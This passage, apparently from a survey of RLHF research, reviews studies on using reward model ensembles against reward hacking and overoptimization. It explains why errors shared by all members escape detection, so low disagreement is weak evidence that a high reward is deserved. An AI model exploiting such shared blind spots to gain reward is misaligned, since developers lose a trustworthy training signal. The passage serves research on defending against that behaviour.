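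Shared pretraining is one likely source of errors that ensemble members share. Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by comparing reward models that differed in their pretraining seeds with ones that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Models that performed similarly on familiar data gave very different rewards once optimisation had shifted the responses. Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ones generalised better. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member.

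Thomas Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion the same year in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. When they selected the best of several responses, combining the members' scores cautiously almost eliminated overoptimization. But their experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Any bias that model shared with the ensemble would not count as an error, so the result may be too favourable.

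Duplicating a full reward model takes a lot of compute and memory, and most developers can't pretrain several models separately. In 2024, Shun Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles that share one language model and differ only in their last layer or their LoRA updates. These ensembles improved both the responses that the reward model selected and the responses of language models trained with it. Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues had earlier trained LoRA reward models with an extra term that pushes their updates apart, and lowered the reward where the members disagreed. These methods can detect only errors on which the members differ, so they miss any preference that all the members inherited from the same pretrained model or learned from the same human comparisons. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a high reward is deserved.
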